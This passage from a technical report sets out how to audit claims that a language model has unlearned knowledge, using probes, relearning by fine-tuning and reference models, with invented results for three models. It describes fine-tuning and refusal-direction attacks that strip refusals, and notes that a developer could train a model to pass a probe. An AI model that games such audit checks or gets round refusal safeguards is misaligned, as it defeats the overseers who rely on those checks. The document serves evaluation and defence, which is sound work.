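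An auditor can try only some of the attacks in $\mathcal A(B)$, so the best score they reach is a lower bound on the maximum. The claim is false if that score exceeds $\tau$, but otherwise it remains unproven because an untried attack could still score above $\tau$.

The budget should list kinds of attack as well as amounts of training, because resistance to one kind may not carry over to another. Proud and Fram trained three models to keep refusing certain questions even after an attacker deleted the direction that controls refusal. The models still refused 89% to almost 100% of the time under that attack, but eight steps of fine-tuning cut refusals to 20% or less. The experiment tested refusals, but a capability-removal method tuned against one attack could have the same weakness.

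The claim must also identify the exact file that the developer will release. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, fine-tuning revived none of the held-out facts in one RMU configuration and 70% of them in another. A good published result for a method therefore can't replace a test of the model itself.

### Choices to fix before the first score

The auditor keeps 800 of the 1,200 cricket questions for scoring. The other 400 can serve both the probe and the relearning test, since each starts from a fresh copy of the model. The auditor fits probes on 200 of them and uses the other 200 to choose the layer and the penalty. The fine-tuning grid uses the same two halves, one for training and one for choosing the settings.

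The auditor also has to decide how far above the reference model a score must be to count as evidence of retention. If $p_A$ and $p_R$ are the accuracies of the audited and reference models on $m$ questions, and $s$ is the standard deviation between retrained copies of the reference, the standard error of the difference is about

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)+p_R(1-p_R)}{m}+2s^2}$$

With 800 questions and an assumed $s$ of 2 points, the standard error of each difference is at most 3.8 points. The procedure below makes four comparisons with the reference. To keep the chance of any false alarm near 5%, a difference counts only if it exceeds 2.24 standard errors, or about 8 points. At this threshold, each comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 12 points. The audit will often miss smaller differences, and the auditor has to state this in the verdict.

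Kaleem's study shows an honest way to handle a plan that fails. Kaleem set the limits on forgetting and damage before the reported runs, and excluded a random seed that missed them instead of retuning it. Kaleem later relaxed the damage limit for NPO, but declared the change and labeled the affected models separately.

Before testing the audited model, the auditor runs every test on the original model, the reference and a suppressed anchor. If the probe can't find cricket in the original, or fine-tuning can't bring it back in the anchor, the auditor has to fix the test or report it as not run. An auditor without a reference can still disprove a claim of no expression, but usually can't interpret a probe or relearning score above chance.

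### The order of the tests and the decision rule

The tests are ordered from those that need the fewest resources to those that need the most, and later tests generally need more access to the model. In the table, "above" means higher than the reference by more than the margin fixed in advance.

| Test | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking the answer texts by probability | Right answer first: above | Claims of no expression, no recovery and equivalence fail. Stop. |
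| | Right answer last: above | The claim of equivalence fails. Continue if the developer claims anything else. |
| | Neither | Continue to the probe. |
| Linear probe | Above | Claims of no readout and equivalence fail. Stop, unless a claim of no recovery still needs a verdict. |
| | Not above | Nothing is certified. Continue to relearning. |
| Relearning | Above, with general knowledge steady | Claims of no recovery and equivalence fail. Stop. |
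| | Not above | Report the claim as not refuted within the stated tests and budget. |

The audit stops early only if a test disproves the claim or a control fails, never because the model passes a test. Kaleem warns that "probe accuracy at chance" is not enough as a stopping rule, since relearning can still reveal what the probe missed.

If the developer claims only that nobody can restore the capability for less than a stated budget, a probe score above the reference can't disprove the claim. The auditor has to run the relearning test whatever the probe score is.

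Stitching can help locate the suppression if the auditor has the original model, but it isn't part of this sequence, and its score shouldn't decide the verdict. The auditor has to repeat each stitch with the donor's options shuffled, as Sharma and Trivedi did, and with a reference model as the receiver.

An experiment by Proud and Fram shows why the extra receiver is necessary. In a 67-million-parameter model, they reset the input vectors of 140 tokens that name entities, which reduced recall of facts about those entities to 6%. Copying in vectors from another model, the donor, through a fitted linear map raised recall to 77–82%. But donor vectors also raised recall from 3% to 60% in a reference model whose training data had excluded the entities, so much of the recovered knowledge could have come from the donor.

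### Three invented models

Suppose three developers have each unlearned cricket from the same 8-billion-parameter model. Each claims that a linear probe can no longer detect knowledge of cricket in the activations and that fine-tuning on up to 200 questions can't restore that knowledge. The scores in this table are invented and are given as percentages. The cricket scores come from the 800 held-out questions.

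| Test (invented scores) | Original | Reference | Suppressed anchor | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer ranked first | 71 | 36 | 33 | 38 | 34 | 35 |
| Right answer ranked last | 7 | 20 | 41 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Linear probe, 200 labels | 66 | 38 | 57 | 55 | 40 | 37 |
| Cricket after fine-tuning | 75 | 41 | 69 | Not run | 63 | 43 |
| Tennis before fine-tuning | 70 | 69 | 68 | 67 | 67 | 69 |
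| Tennis after fine-tuning | 71 | 69 | 69 | Not run | 68 | 70 |

The controls work. The probe finds cricket in both the original model and the suppressed anchor, and fine-tuning brings the anchor to 69%, far above the reference's 41%.

Model A ranks the right answer first about as often as the reference does. It ranks the right answer last 17 points more often, which would disprove a claim that the two models are equivalent, but its developer didn't make that claim. The probe then scores 55%, also 17 points above the reference. The claim that a probe can't read cricket from the activations is therefore false, and the audit ends without any fine-tuning. The auditor reports that Model A still holds readable knowledge of cricket, but makes no claim about how easily someone could get the model to use it.

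Model B passes the first two tests, with a probe score only 2 points above the reference. An auditor who stopped there and reported removal would have been wrong. After fine-tuning on 200 questions, Model B answers 63% of the held-out questions correctly, compared with 41% for the reference after the same training. Subtracting the reference's score from both models, Model B recovered

$$\frac{63-41}{75-41}\approx 65\%$$

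of the original's advantage. Its tennis score rose by only one point, so the training didn't simply repair a damaged model. The claim of no recovery is false, although the probe result still stands as a finding about what a linear classifier can read.

Model C stays within 2 points of the reference on every test. Its score after fine-tuning is 2 points higher, and the 95% upper limit on that difference is about 8 points. Model C could therefore have kept up to about a quarter of the original's advantage without the audit detecting it. The auditor's verdict might read:

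> We found no more knowledge of cricket in Model C than in a comparable model that was never trained on it. We tested for it with 800 factual questions, a linear probe fitted on 200 labeled questions, and fine-tuning on 200 questions with 20 combinations of settings. The same probe and fine-tuning detected knowledge in a model built to hide it. We would probably have missed a difference smaller than 8 points. We did not test larger training budgets, other kinds of attack, or skills beyond recalling facts.

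The verdict doesn't use the word "removed". *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) recommends similar restraint for personal data. It proposes testing whether forgetting holds up across different ways of reaching the same information, but doesn't claim that this would prove the information is inaccessible.

### What the audit report should contain

The audit report should include enough detail for another auditor to repeat the audit and for a reader to see which tests could have changed the verdict.

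| Entry | What the auditor records |
|---|---|
| Claim | The capability, which of the four claims the developer makes, and the recovery budget |
| Model | A cryptographic hash of the released file, and the precision used |
| Reference | Its size and training data, how it differs from the audited model, and the number of retrained copies |
| Questions | Their source and number, how they were split, and whether a word count can answer them |
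| Advance choices | Labels, layers, fine-tuning settings and margin, with the date they were fixed |
| Controls | Scores of the original, the suppressed anchor and probes fitted on shuffled labels |
| Results | Every score with its uncertainty, including scores before and after fine-tuning on a subject the model should keep |
| Deviations | Changes made after the first score, and planned tests that were not run |
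| Verdict | Refuted, not refuted within the stated tests and budget, or inconclusive |

Kaleem recommends that reports include at least one internal test and one recovery test, along with the probability the model assigns to the forgotten answer, compared with the probability from a model that was never taught it. Kaleem also tells readers to expect the tests to disagree. The auditor shouldn't average the results into one score, because a reassuring probe result could then offset a failed relearning test. Averaging would make Model B in the invented case look much safer than it is.

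### What developers, evaluators and regulators do now

Among developers, OpenAI has published the most detailed example of a fine-tuning test before an open-weight release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the company's gpt-oss-120b model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, whereas the grid that Model C withstood would cost about a dollar.

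OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, to stop the model's refusals and improve its skills. In biology, it also trained the model to search the web. The resulting model did slightly better than OpenAI's o3 on one of the company's biology benchmarks and worse on the others. OpenAI's model card reports that an internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached the company's "High" risk threshold in either field. METR (2025), an independent evaluator, reviewed the fine-tuning method but did not assess the model's overall capabilities or the merits of releasing it.

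This attack measures how capable an attacker could make the model, whether the capability was hidden in the weights or learned during the attack. That may be what matters most for a release decision. But a removal audit has to distinguish hidden capability from newly learned capability, and Wallace and colleagues did not run the same attack on a model that had never learned the material. They also did not fine-tune the rival open models, which they acknowledge understates what those models could do.

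The study includes one check on data removal. OpenAI had filtered harmful material out of the training data for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had not had the same cut and scored about as well on general benchmarks. After similar training to stop refusals, the two models also performed about equally in biology. The comparison therefore showed no substantial effect of the cut, although other differences between the models may have hidden one.

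Government evaluators have tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, the model whose hacking skills Moonshot said it had reduced. The US standards agency NIST reports that K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts. TechInformed reports that K3 failed to run code of its choice in any of 41 tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the best comparison models succeeded in 20 on average. Although results like these can show that a model has a capability, they can't show that a developer has removed one, because they record only what the model does as released. Moonshot's published case for the data cuts in K3.1 Pro also consists of task scores.

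The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models comes closer to requiring a relearning test. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Signatories agree to test whether their safety measures work under adversarial pressure, and the chapter gives fine-tuning attacks as an example. The depth of testing depends on how much the company relies on the measure, so a company whose safety case relied on unlearning would have good reason to include such an attack.

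The chapter also provides for evaluators to have access to activations "as appropriate", but it doesn't require a linear probe or set a separate standard for claims of removal. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which is enough time for the tests in the cricket audit but not for one person to write the 1,200 questions as well. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says companies may show compliance with the law in other ways, and gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission's enforcement powers begin.

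### Should a probe be a standard requirement?

The obvious argument for requiring a probe is that it adds almost no time to an audit. A probe is also easier to repeat than fine-tuning. Two auditors who use ridge regression with the same activations, labels and penalty will get the same probe, because its weights come from a formula. Fine-tuning results depend on the learning rate, the number of steps and the random seed, so a developer and an auditor could disagree about whether an attack was fair.

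There is also evidence that probes would catch simple failures. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, five published unlearning methods left a probe with perfect accuracy on a small model that had memorized one sentence, and four showed the same pattern on Pythia-70M, even though the models' outputs had changed by as much as 62 nats. Goel and colleagues propose using their probe-based measure of residual knowledge as a quick warning to trigger further work on a model. Besides fine-tuning attacks, the measure predicted the success of attacks based on orthogonalization, which removes a direction from the model, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.56. Those correlations are strong enough to help decide which models to examine first, but too weak to clear any of them.

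The main argument against requiring probes is that companies and the public would treat a pass as certification that the capability was removed. But probes have missed knowledge that relearning revealed, and a developer who knows the probe can train the model to pass it. *Measure, Don't Optimize* concludes that internal audits should be an independent check, and opposes using them as certificates of deletion or as training targets without further validation.

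It would also be hard to set a pass mark in a standard. Yong and colleagues fitted a probe on an image classifier retrained without the forgotten class of CIFAR-10, and it recognized 45% of that class. In the similar experiments described earlier, Bhattacharjee and colleagues got 66% and Gao and colleagues got 77%. The studies differed in their networks and training, and not all used the same forgotten class. With a fixed pass mark of 50%, the retrained network in one study would pass and those in the other two would fail, although none of them had been trained on the forgotten class. A workable standard would therefore have to require a comparison with a reference model, which takes far more computation than the probe. Yong and colleagues call the probe a useful sanity check but an incomplete account of whether a network matches a retrained one.

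Access is a further obstacle when companies keep their models behind an interface. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) compares testing such a model through its outputs alone to doing biology without a microscope, and argues for giving outside evaluators more access. Companies may reply that this risks leaking trade secrets and takes up staff time. They can reduce the risk by running the auditor's code on their own computers and returning only the scores, if the auditor can verify which model they ran it on. These objections no longer apply once a company releases a model's weights, but by then it is too late to stop people from downloading a model that fails the audit, so the company would have to give the auditor access before release.

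The objections are strong against a rule that lets a model pass by scoring low on a probe. They are much weaker against a rule that treats a high score as a failure but a low score as no evidence of removal, and that requires developers who claim to have removed factual knowledge to publish the probe score beside a reference score. For open-weight models, the rule should also require a relearning test with a stated budget, since an attacker would try fine-tuning. Probes are poorly suited to skills such as exploiting software, so for those the rule should instead rely on task scores before and after fine-tuning.
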